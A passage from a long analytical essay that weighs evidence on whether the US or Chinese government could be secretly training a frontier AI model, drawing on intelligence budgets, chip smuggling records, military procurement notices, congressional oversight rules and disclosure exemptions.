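If no programme exists, there is nothing true to leak, so the likelihood ratio for continued silence is roughly one minus the chance of exposure. For 500 people over three years, the table implies a ratio between 0.71 and 0.99, and 0.85 seems a reasonable compromise. For 5,000 people over five years, the range is 0.03 to 0.90, which is too wide to be much use, though about 0.5 would be defensible. The absence of leaks is therefore decent evidence against a programme as big as a large company, but weak evidence against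 a team in one guarded building.

### What governments might find if they searched

Scher lists eight ways to find or deter covert AI projects under a treaty, roughly in order of priority: whistleblowers, intelligence gathering on known suspects, a wider search for unknown ones, interviews with researchers and officials, search warrants, clear orders from national leaders, lie detection and sting operations. A member of the public can listen to whistleblowers and read what researchers publish, but can do almost none of the rest.

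The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled how well such a search might work in a 2026 scenario where the United States and China agree to regulate AI together and check each other's compliance. The group's *AI 2040* calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains the method. The two governments would tell chipmakers to sell only to licensed customers and would trace existing chips through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. They would then move the chips to data centres that the other side could audit. The forecasters expect these steps to account for 98.5% of existing chips. They assume that China hides the other 1.5% and uses it to train the most dangerous military AI it can. They calculate that this project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive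 advantage.

The share of computing power that could be hidden is very uncertain. The forecasters are 80% confident that if China started diverting chips a year before the deal, it could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence. In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100e out of about 200 million worldwide. The forecasters think the two governments would very likely detect a project that big, but they are really confident of detection only by 2040, when they expect much better lie detectors and ways of monitoring chips. Members of the team had different intuitions and still consider the question unsettled.

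For comparison, 1.5% of the 20.2 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 is about 300,000. That is enough for two simultaneous training runs the size of Grok 4's, but only about a third of what OpenAI was using for research. In a summary of the plan for a podcast, Rodriguez and Cox similarly report that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with open projects.

The 98.5% figure assumes an international agreement, access to sales records, inspectors in data centres and two governments that are each trying hard to catch the other. None of that exists now, so the figure is not the chance that somebody would already have noticed a secret American programme. Foreign intelligence agencies may well be looking for one, but they would have little reason to tell the public what they found.

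### What an insider can lawfully do

A 1998 law lets US intelligence employees and contractors report serious wrongdoing to an inspector general as an "urgent concern". The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. If it is, the head of the agency has seven more days to send it to the intelligence committees of Congress. An employee whose complaint is not forwarded can approach the committees directly, but must first tell the agency and follow its instructions for protecting secrets. Later rules forbid managers to retaliate, for example by taking away the employee's security clearance.

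These routes would reveal little to the public. The committees normally keep such complaints secret. An urgent concern also has to involve something like a serious abuse, a breach of the law or a false statement to Congress. A disagreement about policy doesn't qualify, so an engineer on a lawful, properly funded AI programme would have nothing to report.

Anyone who gives classified information to a journalist risks prosecution under the Espionage Act, and that threat must keep many people quiet. But some leakers aren't trying to expose wrongdoing. Jack Teixeira, a young member of the Air National Guard, received a 15-year prison sentence in 2024 for sharing secret documents with friends on the chat service Discord. Prosecutors said he wanted to impress them.

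Scher favors rewarding whistleblowers, citing the US financial regulator, which pays them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes formal channels for dissent and stronger whistleblower protection inside a government-led project. Those channels would help officials learn about problems, but wouldn't necessarily reveal the project's existence to outsiders.

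An internal report can still reach the public by accident. In 1973 the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's legal charter. The replies filled nearly 700 pages and became known as the "family jewels". In December 1974 the New York Times revealed some of the activities they described. Scher cites Schlesinger's order as a precedent for leaders who want their staff to obey the rules.

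### How to grade a claimed insider

Hagen mentions Lloyd Jowers, who said he had played a small part in the murder of Martin Luther King and implicated government agencies. A civil jury believed him, but the government did not. Hagen uses the case to show that a confession may not settle the matter, which is another weakness in the argument that someone would have talked. He doesn't offer it as proof of a plot.

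The table applies five tests to two well-known insiders. Snowden revealed PRISM in 2013. David Grusch, a former intelligence officer, told Congress in 2023 that the United States was hiding a programme to recover craft of non-human origin.

| Test | What to ask about a secret AI model | Snowden | Grusch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | Did this person work on the training, or only hear about it? | Worked on NSA systems | Relied mainly on what others told him |
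| Checkable detail | Are there dates, sites, contractors and numbers of chips? | Named programmes and companies | Gave few details in public |
| Documents | Are there files that a forger would struggle to make? | Thousands | None in public to prove the main claim |
| Independent confirmation | Does anyone with separate access agree? | Officials soon acknowledged PRISM | A Pentagon office found no evidence |
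| Willingness to testify | Will this person risk a penalty for lying? | Gave his name, but stayed abroad | Testified under oath |

Grusch did best on the last test, which is probably the least useful of the five. Testifying under oath makes a deliberate lie less likely, but a sincere witness can still repeat a false story. The Pentagon office that contradicted him isn't independent of the government, so a believer can discount its report, but his main claim would still be unconfirmed.

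Leaked documents are weaker evidence than they used to be, because AI can produce a convincing memo or slide in seconds. Their value depends on details that others can check. If an alleged secret file lists a substation, its capacity and the month it will open, an observer can test that prediction with a photograph.

Anonymous claims with no such detail should barely change anyone's estimate that a secret programme exists. People post them about every large technology, so they would appear with or without a programme. If the chance of seeing such a claim this year is 99% with a programme and 95% without, the likelihood ratio is 1.04. Testimony from a named engineer with direct access, supported by checkable files and a second source who had never met the engineer, might have a ratio of 100. That would raise a reader's estimate from 1% to about 50%.

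Firsthand accounts need particular care with AI, because an honest insider can be wrong about who made a model. An analyst who uses Claude Gov, for example, may think the government built it. Someone who helped train a model, or saw the order to begin, is a much better witness than someone who only used it.

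## Budgets, contracts and disclosure rules

A secret programme that rents its chips and keeps its staff quiet still has to pay the rent out of some budget. The US government publishes quite a lot about its budget, so spending is a useful test where chip counts are the weakest evidence.

### The published totals

The US intelligence budget has two parts. The National Intelligence Program pays for the CIA, the NSA and other agencies that mainly serve policymakers, and the Military Intelligence Program pays for intelligence that supports military operations. Since 2007 the law has required the government to publish the national total within 30 days after each fiscal year ends, according to *IC Budget*, a page from ODNI, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. The Pentagon also publishes the military total, though no law requires it to. The fiscal year runs from October to September,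 so fiscal 2027 began in October 2026.

| Fiscal year | National ($ billion) | Military ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 71.7 | 27.9 | 99.6 |
| 2024 | 76.5 | 29.8 | 106.3 |
| 2025 | 73.3 | 27.8 | 101.1 |
| 2026 | 78.1 | 30.9 | 109.0 |
| 2027 (requested) | 81.9 | 50.0 | 131.9 |

These figures come from ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations* and *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget*. They leave out some related spending, such as on drones whose main purpose isn't collecting intelligence.

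The military intelligence request for 2027 is 62% above the 2026 figure, and the Pentagon hasn't published a breakdown. Most of the increase is in line with the whole defence request, which rose by about 42%, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). At that rate, military intelligence would have reached $43.9 billion, which leaves about $6 billion to explain. The 2027 request also can't have paid for a separate programme that was already ahead of the companies when the fiscal year began.

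The Pentagon's total spending on AI is harder to determine because much of it is included in other programmes. For fiscal 2026 it asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, mostly drones. For 2027 it asked for $58.5 billion for AI and the networks that connect commanders with their forces, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*. That figure excludes drones. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that funding for one autonomous weapons office would rise from $225.9 million in 2026 to $54.6 billion.

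The most relevant budget item is $46 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure". The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) describes government-owned computing centres, some of which would support "a strategic training core". The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti went through the budget documents, and its article *Пентагон запрашивает средства на создание единой ИИ-инфраструктуры* divides the sum into $29.5 billion for supercomputers and chips, $12.3 billion for data centres and $4.2 billion for related equipment. These amounts add up to the official total.

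Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50–60 billion. At that price, $46 billion would buy 0.8 to 0.9 GW, or newer chips equivalent to roughly a million H100s. That is slightly more computing power than OpenAI used for research at the end of 2025. The Pentagon has therefore publicly requested enough hardware to train frontier models, although it also wants to use some of it to run models near the battlefield.

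The Pentagon may never get the $46 billion, which is part of a $350 billion package it hoped to get through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the majority party pass a budget bill without opposition votes. In May 2026, Breaking Defense's *Here's what's at risk if the Pentagon's $350B reconciliation gambit fails* reported that Congress had put the package off indefinitely. The regular budget would not automatically fill the gap. For example, Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* points out that the procurement plans list no regular annual funding for the $4.2 billion in equipment.

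Officials justified the request by saying they wanted to stop funding "scattered clusters" of AI chips, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. This is only mild evidence against a large hidden fleet, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 0.8, because the people who write budget requests might not know about one. If Congress pays for the new centres, outsiders will have to rethink their tests, because the chips and buildings would be public knowledge and only the models the Pentagon trained there would be secret.

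### What it would cost to keep pace

A secret programme that matched OpenAI's research computing would have needed about 54,000 H100e at the start of 2024 and 218,000 a year later. These figures assume that OpenAI's research computing quadrupled each year, as its total computing did, and reached 870,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Another quadrupling would take the programme to 3.5 million by the end of 2026.

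Suppose also that it rented H100s at $2 an hour, a plausible price for a long contract. One chip would then cost $17,520 a year. In the table, each year's average is the midpoint between its starting and ending values. The table compares the rent with the two intelligence budgets for the fiscal year with the same number.

| Year | Average H100e | Rent | Share of the intelligence budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
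| 2024 | 136,000 | $2.4 billion | 2% |
| 2025 | 544,000 | $9.5 billion | 9% |
| 2026 | 2.2 million | $38 billion | 35% |

Staff would add comparatively little to the cost, since even 500 specialists at $2 million each would come to $1 billion a year. Buying the hardware would be much more expensive at first. Adding about 1.6 to 2 GW during 2026 would cost roughly $80–120 billion, about as much as the two intelligence budgets combined.

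The estimates could easily be wrong by half, because newer chips often cost less to rent for the same amount of computing, while secure buildings cost more. A different price wouldn't change how quickly the rent grows. Between 2024 and 2025 the programme's rent would have risen by about $7 billion, while the published intelligence total fell by $5 billion. In 2026 the rent would have risen by nearly $29 billion and the total by only $8 billion. If the money came from the intelligence budgets, the agencies would have had to cut about $12 billion from other work in 2025 and a further $21 billion in 2026.

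Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported. That is nearly seven times the two intelligence budgets combined. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) puts the Pentagon's request for all its procurement and research in 2027 at $756.8 billion, only slightly more than the four companies' total. Not all of the $725 billion is for AI, but we can't assume that a government can outspend this industry.

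### Where the money could be hidden

A single training run of Grok 4's size would cost about $700 million in rent, or 0.6% of the two intelligence budgets. Nobody outside could see that. The $2.4 billion for 2024 could probably be hidden too, and there are several places to put it:

- **Classified budget lines.** The public lists of procurement and research programmes include entries with a total and no description. The Air Force's budget also contains money that the service doesn't control and passes on to other agencies, mostly for secret work. This came to $38.2 billion in its request for 2021.
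- **Ordinary defence accounts.** National intelligence money often sits inside accounts with dull names. OMB's *FY2026 Department of War Apportionment* (2025), a letter from the White House budget office, refers to "shadow" apportionments that normally set the intelligence share of each account.
- **Computing budgets.** The Pentagon gives little more than totals for 50–60% of its spending on information technology, according to the market analysts behind GovWin IQ's *Defense FY 2026 IT and Cyberspace Activities Budget Highlights*.
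- **Programmes with a public name and secret contents.** The 2027 request has $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence". The public description is that it "will accelerate disruptive capabilities", with details available only to people with clearance.

The AI-Enabled Deterrence line has perhaps the most suspicious title in the budget. The money would rent enough computing power for more than three training runs of Grok 4's size, but it is only a sixteenth of what keeping pace would have cost in 2026. It also depends on the same stalled package as the new data centres, so it isn't evidence that a programme exists now.

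The Pentagon started fiscal 2026 with $382.4 billion from earlier years that it could still spend but hadn't yet committed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations*. Some people suspect that it could use such money for secret AI, but Congress had provided the money for particular purposes, such as ships and aircraft. The Pentagon sends Congress a baseline for each programme and reports later transfers against it, and large transfers need the approval of congressional committees.

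Others point out that the Pentagon failed every full audit from 2018 to 2025. The auditors couldn't confirm the accounts, often because records of equipment and property were poor. Poor records make it easier to divert a small sum, but $38 billion for a secret AI programme would still have to come out of other programmes' budgets.

Taking that much money from the intelligence agencies would be hard to miss. In 2013 the Washington Post used Snowden's documents to publish a breakdown of the national intelligence budget, which gave $14.7 billion to the CIA, just under $11 billion to the NSA and a little over $10 billion to the office that runs spy satellites. If all three have grown in line with the total, they now get about $53 billion together. The AI programme would have needed about 70% of that. Satellite makers would have lost orders and had to tell their shareholders, and thousands of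 intelligence staff would have lost their jobs.

The rest of the defence budget could absorb the cost more easily, but $38 billion is about as much as everything the Air Force planned to pass on to other agencies in 2021. Journalists also look for sudden jumps in spending requests. When the Pentagon requested the extra money for its autonomous weapons office, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) immediately noted that it seemed to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme.

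A likelihood ratio of about 0.4 seems fair for the lack of any visible gap in spending, if the hypothesis is a government-funded programme that kept pace with the companies through 2026. This evidence counts against such a programme whether it rents or owns its chips, whereas the chip accounts hardly affect one that rents. If the state owns the chips, the two tests partly measure the same thing, so multiplying their ratios would count some of the evidence twice. For a single large run, the spending ratio is close to 1.

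A company could pay for the model itself in return for a favour such as a large contract or lighter regulation. In 2026, it would have to hide a $38 billion expense from its shareholders. Because the company would have paid for the model, this would look more like the government getting early access than running a separate programme.

### How to read the records

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
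|---|---|---|
| Budget justification books | The cost, purpose and history of each programme | Most details of classified lines |
| Notices on SAM.gov, the federal purchasing site | What an office wants to buy | Secret purchases and private approaches to suppliers |
| Contract databases and the Pentagon's daily announcements | The supplier, the maximum value and the money committed | Classified contracts |
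| Construction notices | The site, the size and the builder | What will run inside |

The budget books are the best place to start. The P-1 lists procurement programmes and the R-1 lists research programmes. Each research programme has a code, so a reader can follow it even if officials rename it. A large new line with a vague description deserves attention, as does an old line that suddenly doubles.

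A strange name in a budget can mislead people for years. A 1985 budget document listed a project called Aurora, and many aviation enthusiasts concluded that the Air Force was building a hypersonic spy plane. Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secret aircraft division, later wrote that Aurora was a code name for money for the competition to build the B-2 bomber, which was still secret in 1985.

An outsider could have known the agency, location and approximate cost of the NSA's data centre in Utah years before it opened, although nobody said what its computers would do. The Salt Lake Tribune found the project in public budget papers in July 2009, and officials announced it that October. In 2010 the Army Corps of Engineers, which manages construction for the armed forces, advertised for builders. It awarded the main contract, worth about $1.2 billion, to a joint venture of three construction companies.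 Work began in January 2011, and the centre opened in about 2014. The NSA would have needed about 15 sites with as much power as the Utah centre to match OpenAI's research computing at the end of 2025.

Contracts for AI models reveal less. When the Pentagon hired OpenAI in 2025, it used an "other transaction" agreement, which is exempt from most of the rules for ordinary government contracts. The one-paragraph public announcement gave a maximum value of $200 million, but the government committed just under $2 million at signing. Headlines nearly always report the maximum. In some agreements of this kind, the Pentagon pays a consortium manager, who then pays the member doing the work, so the public database may not name that member. The law also lets the Pentagon withhold a bidder's business plans and technical information for five years.

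A notice can also be a poor guide to what an office already has. In August 2026 officials publicly asked companies for a system to replace the slow manual process staff use to decide what is secret. In October the deputy defence secretary ordered a trial of an AI system that, according to his memorandum, the Air Force had already created. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that officials complained in the August notice of frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Because officials often classify things unnecessarily, an AI project's secrecy is weak evidence of how advanced it is.

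### What The Intercept's lawsuit produced

Anyone can request records under the Freedom of Information Act. An agency is supposed to reply within 20 working days, but difficult requests often take months or years, and the requester may have to sue.

The Intercept worked with Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology to get the Pentagon's AI contracts. It asked only for final, signed documents, explicitly excluding drafts. The files it obtained include a version of OpenAI's agreement, numbered P00003, and a separate document in which both sides accepted a version with that number on 6 February 2026. The public learned of the files on 8 September, seven months after the signatures, and only because of a lawsuit.

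None of the files was marked as a draft, which made it harder to settle the dispute over whether the text of P00003 was one. A Pentagon official suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing". The release of a document doesn't show that it took effect, so readers still have to check.

The files provide almost no evidence about whether a government has built its own model, because OpenAI's contract would be unlikely to mention one. They also reveal little about how good the companies' adapted models are, because the Pentagon blacked out most of the text in some of the files.

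A direct question about a secret model would probably reveal even less. Agencies can withhold classified information and trade secrets, and a separate law protects information about the NSA's activities. Agencies can also refuse to say whether any records exist, which is known as a "Glomar response". They can give that answer whether or not they have anything to hide, so it has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

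### Public registers and their exemptions

Most US government agencies have to publish a yearly list of their uses of AI. The lists for 2024 covered more than 1,700 uses at 37 agencies. But the Pentagon doesn't have to list its uses individually, and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The Pentagon has also struggled to keep an internal list. Its 2021 inventory had 685 AI projects and left out classified ones, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

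European rules have similar gaps. The EU AI Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe must notify the European Commission if training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations, well below the number used to train Grok 4. A defence ministry that trained an equally large model only for its own forces would not have to. If the ministry later used the model for civilian work as well, the Act would apply.

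The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a separate treaty on AI for signature in 2024. The treaty does not cover national defence. Governments can also exempt activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still comply with international law.

These exemptions apply to everything from translation software to a possible frontier model, so they don't indicate that governments are hiding something extraordinary. They also mean that a missing entry in a public register isn't evidence against a secret model.

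### What Congress has to be told

Every year, the Pentagon must report on its special access programmes to the armed services committees and the subcommittees that decide defence spending in both the House and the Senate. The report describes each programme and estimates its cost. The Pentagon must also notify them 30 days before it starts a new one.

For an especially sensitive programme, the defence secretary can waive the normal report but must then give the information to the chair and the most senior minority member of each group, eight people in all.

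| Type of programme | Who in Congress learns of it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classified programme | The relevant committees | Perhaps a total or an unexplained line |
| Acknowledged special access programme | The four defence groups | That it exists |
| Unacknowledged special access programme | The four defence groups | Nothing |
| Waived special access programme | Eight members, from both parties | Nothing |
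| A company's own unreleased model | Nobody, as a rule | Whatever the company chooses to say |

Intelligence agencies have a separate duty to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees informed of their activities. For the most sensitive covert operations, the president can limit the notice to eight congressional leaders, most of whom are not among the eight in the table.

Auditors can check some of what officials tell Congress. The GAO has staff with clearances for special access programmes and can examine much of the Pentagon's secret work. It has less power over the intelligence agencies, which can refuse to give it information about their core activities. The CIA's director can also approve some spending without showing receipts. The Pentagon's own inspector general can also investigate. The defence secretary can stop an inquiry to protect secret plans or intelligence, but the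 inspector general must tell Congress within 30 days. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's, which may have made their successors more cautious.

Congress has begun to ask about advanced AI specifically. Fox News' *Congress unveils $900B defense bill targeting China tech bans investment crackdown* reports that the defence bill for 2026 created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to make long-range forecasts and recommend policy. Its subjects include artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The committee must report to Congress by the end of January 2027. The same law requires the Pentagon to set up a team to assess the AI models it uses. Neither provision requires a report on every large training run, so Congress would most likely learn of a secret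 model through the older rules for classified programmes.

The public may therefore know nothing about a lawful secret programme for decades, but some elected officials should know. Truman didn't know the details of the Manhattan Project, for example, but President Roosevelt had approved it, and in 1944 Stimson briefed a handful of congressional leaders because he needed Congress to keep paying for it.

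The claim that no elected official knows is much stronger, because it requires someone to break the law and find the money elsewhere. That has happened on a small scale. In the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, White House staff secretly sold weapons to Iran and used some of the profits to support rebels in Nicaragua, but the operation handled tens of millions of dollars, not billions. In 2009, CIA director Leon Panetta told Congress that the agency had hidden a counterterrorism programme from it for about eight years. The programme never became fully operational.

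Members of Congress can also miss the importance of what they hear in a briefing. They have few cleared staff and can't test a model themselves, so they depend on the agency's description. An official could truthfully describe a frontier model as "advanced data analysis" and mention its cost without saying how it compares with ChatGPT.

Mark Warner's alarm about Mythos is better evidence against a superior model at an intelligence agency than against one elsewhere in the Pentagon. As the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, he should have known about any NSA or CIA model that was better than Mythos. But he is not one of the eight members of Congress who must be told about a waived Pentagon programme.

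## China and other states

The tests that rely on published budgets and congressional oversight hardly work in China. It publishes no intelligence budget, and its legislature doesn't check the armed forces as American committees do. It declared a defence budget of about $246 billion in 2025 but didn't break it down by programme. At American prices, renting enough chips to keep pace with OpenAI's research through 2026 would have cost about 15% of that budget, which a determined government could afford. Purchases and research papers are more informative, because the Chinese army is surprisingly open about what it buys and its scientists publish a lot.

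### State control without a separate track

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Communist Party rather than the government, and Xi Jinping chairs the commission that commands it. The party also has great power over private companies. A 2017 law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and state funds own stakes in some AI developers, including Zhipu. A Chinese company that refused the PLA would be in a much weaker position than Anthropic, which could refuse the Pentagon's terms and go to court.

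The Chinese state could probably acquire and use almost any model made in China, so officials who want a company's best model don't need to build a rival to it. The state would have a separate track only if it also decided what to train. The party's influence over DeepSeek or Zhipu is therefore very weak evidence of one.

In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu, according to Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), but they did not say what the visitors discussed. The visits would fit either an army arranging early access or an ordinary customer. The report from the House Homeland Security Committee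 (2026) has a classified annex, so the committees may know more than they published.

China has state laboratories that train general models. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. That comparison makes Wu Dao look stronger than it was, because it used only some of its parameters for each input. The same year, Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and Huawei trained PanGu-α on 2,048 Huawei chips. Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes the InternLM models. These laboratories were near the front of Chinese AI in 2021, but private companies have since overtaken them. The laboratories publish much of their work, so anyone can see that it isn't ahead.

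China has also left large computers out of the public rankings. In 2021 specialists learned that it had two unlisted supercomputers as fast as any in the world. Researchers used one of them, a Sunway machine, to test training a model with 14.5 trillion parameters, and reported a speed of just over 10¹⁸ operations a second. About 2,500 H100s running at 40% of their peak would match that. So China can keep a big machine out of the rankings for a while, but the Sunway machine was far too small for a frontier training run today.

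### What the Chinese army asks its suppliers for

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, is the largest public study of the PLA's AI purchases. It covers more than 9,000 unclassified requests to suppliers from January 2023 to December 2024. The PLA wanted software to identify submarines by sound, predict unrest from news and social media, and control more than 80 aircraft at once. One unit asked for a system to make deepfakes (convincing fake videos and recordings) from material in at least ten languages.

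Most of these projects had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months. That is enough time to adapt a model or connect it to a database, but not to build a large data centre and train a frontier model in it. One request did call for "large foundation models", but it was for a system that would make several general and specialised models work together. The researchers found no request for a major weapons system either, so the PLA must buy a lot through other channels.

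*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 article by McFaul and Bresnick, reports later notices that request models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, a company best known for speech recognition. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui wanted a hacker training ground that could use DeepSeek for "intelligent attack". Another unit wanted DeepSeek to help control unmanned vehicles in groups. As far as McFaul and Bresnick know, China's best models come from its commercial laboratories, not the government.

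DeepSeek seems to have been the PLA's favourite in 2025. A dozen tenders that Reuters saw that year indicated the use of its models, and only one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents in six months that explicitly called for DeepSeek. The House committees cite requests for other models too, one from October 2024 for Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network and one from January 2026 for servers that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen.

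According to the Jamestown Foundation, staff at a PLA artillery academy found that DeepSeek's R1 was too large for small drones, while the more compact V3 sometimes chose targets too aggressively. They were discussing which public model to use despite these flaws, and seem not to have been told of a better military model, if one existed.

The Chinese military buys AI from both state-owned and private companies. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* identified 1,560 organisations among the winners of 2,857 AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. Newer companies from outside the traditional defence industry won 764 contracts, although CSET concluded that state-owned firms still led overall. Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts that the Jamestown Foundation found. If the military already had the best model, it might still need contractors to install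 it, but it would have no reason to specify DeepSeek.

These notices are good evidence against a secret general model in wide use across the PLA, and a likelihood ratio of about 0.3 seems fair. The Pentagon's behaviour justified a lower ratio, 0.1, because it had to replace its main supplier during a war while outsiders watched. Nothing similar has happened in China, and the notices leave out classified purchases. They are much weaker evidence against a secret model used only within one closed unit, for which the ratio would be about 0.9.

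### Military models that start from somebody else's

Chinese military scientists have described several language models of their own. In a 2024 paper, researchers including some at the PLA's Academy of Military Science presented ChatBIT, which they built from a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's open-weight model, Llama. They fine-tuned it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a tiny amount by the standards of pre-training. In May 2025, one PLA laboratory requested sixteen H100 chips for research with "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B. "DeepSeek-70B" was probably a version of Llama, also an American model, that DeepSeek had trained further.

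The Chinese company DataExa launched a military model called Tianji in 2023. It answers questions, plans missions and compiles intelligence. China Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* reports that its versions range from 7 billion to more than 130 billion parameters, and that a 130-billion-parameter version can run on about six Huawei chips. DataExa also offers to combine Tianji with DeepSeek, which would make little sense if Tianji were much better than DeepSeek.

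The most ambitious proposal is a December 2024 patent application in which a state-owned defence institute suggested training a model on several kinds of secret intelligence, including intercepted signals and reports from human sources (Recorded Future, 2025). Such a model could be the best in the world at Chinese intelligence work. But it would be specialised, and a patent application doesn't show that anyone has built it.

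Distillation is another short cut. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026), published in July, describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, most of them collected by the Jamestown Foundation. The review found that military researchers had trained their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Unit 96941, which works on military intelligence and cyber warfare, had used GPT-3.5 to summarise software code. According to NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*, the unit then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that would run inside military networks.

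GPT-3.5 was more than two years old when the unit published its paper in 2025. A unit with access to a better Chinese model would have had little need for GPT-3.5. But the unit may have run the experiment long before it published the paper, and it might not know about a secret programme elsewhere.

Some military researchers are now studying how to stop others from distilling Chinese models. This research would be just as useful to DeepSeek, or to any other developer whose model answers questions from outsiders, so it doesn't show that the military has a secret model to protect.

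### How many chips a hidden programme could have

Chips are a bigger obstacle for China than money or electricity. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, and a very large training run needs only two. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

C4ADS, a non-profit organisation in Washington, traces illicit trade through public records. In a report of September 2026, C4ADS (2026) described three ways in which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China:

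- Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 of them for $1.7 million. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.
- From 2023 to 2025, traders diverted 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia.
- Megaspeed, the Singaporean company in the smuggling allegations, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. Its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

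The universities paid about $30,000 per chip. At that price, the 50 shipments would have held roughly 450 chips, and Megaspeed would have imported about 150,000. Only Megaspeed handled enough chips for a training run the size of Grok 4's, and nobody has shown that the Chinese state received its chips. If the universities' 56 chips were as fast as H100s, a run that size would take them about 700 years.

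C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that the records mention explicitly. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that buyers often hide Nvidia chips inside large orders for many products. But even if C4ADS found only one purchase in a hundred, the universities would have bought 5,600 chips, or 4% of what the run needs.

Other searches of procurement records have found similarly small amounts. The business-intelligence firm WireScreen examined more than 3,800 records and identified a network of 374 companies (Costello, 2026, *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*). About 500 of the records showed military units seeking Nvidia products between 2019 and 2025, often just one server with eight chips (Thubron, *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims*). The Wire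 China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that 23 of Nvidia's Chinese partners had won contracts from buyers that were blacklisted or had military ties. The average contract was worth about $250,000, roughly the price of one eight-chip server.

One of these buyers is Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles. In October 2026 its management school bought two H200s, a newer relative of the H100, for 874,700 yuan ($123,000). In January its cybersecurity school had rented eight H200s for seven months for 441,700 yuan, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia H200 Chips in China*. Renting eight chips for seven months cost about as much as buying one. The cybersecurity school wanted them for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it was presumably improving an existing model.

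These low rents are a reason to look for hidden computing in commercial data centres. Reuters couldn't establish where the rented servers were, according to The Insider's *Китайские военные университеты закупают запрещенные американские ИИ-чипы Nvidia в обход санкций США*. A secret programme could rent from many suppliers, or the state could order a cloud company to set chips aside.

The Chinese state could also use Chinese chips. A spokesperson for Nvidia told The Wire China that China had "millions of domestic chips, more than enough for every military use". Nvidia has a reason to say this, because it wants permission to sell more chips to China, and most Chinese chips are slower than an H100. Still, the state could divert chips from Huawei, and outsiders would be less likely to notice because they know less about Huawei's sales than about Nvidia's.

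| Chips | Number | Compared with a run of Grok 4's size | Compared with OpenAI's research at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented university purchases | 56 | 0.04% | 0.006% |
| WireScreen's 500 cases, if each was for eight chips | 4,000 | 3% | 0.5% |
| All chips smuggled into China, by Epoch AI's median estimate | 660,000 H100e | 4.6 times | 76% |
| All chips with Chinese owners in Epoch AI's accounts | 1.12 million H100e | 7.7 times | 1.3 times |

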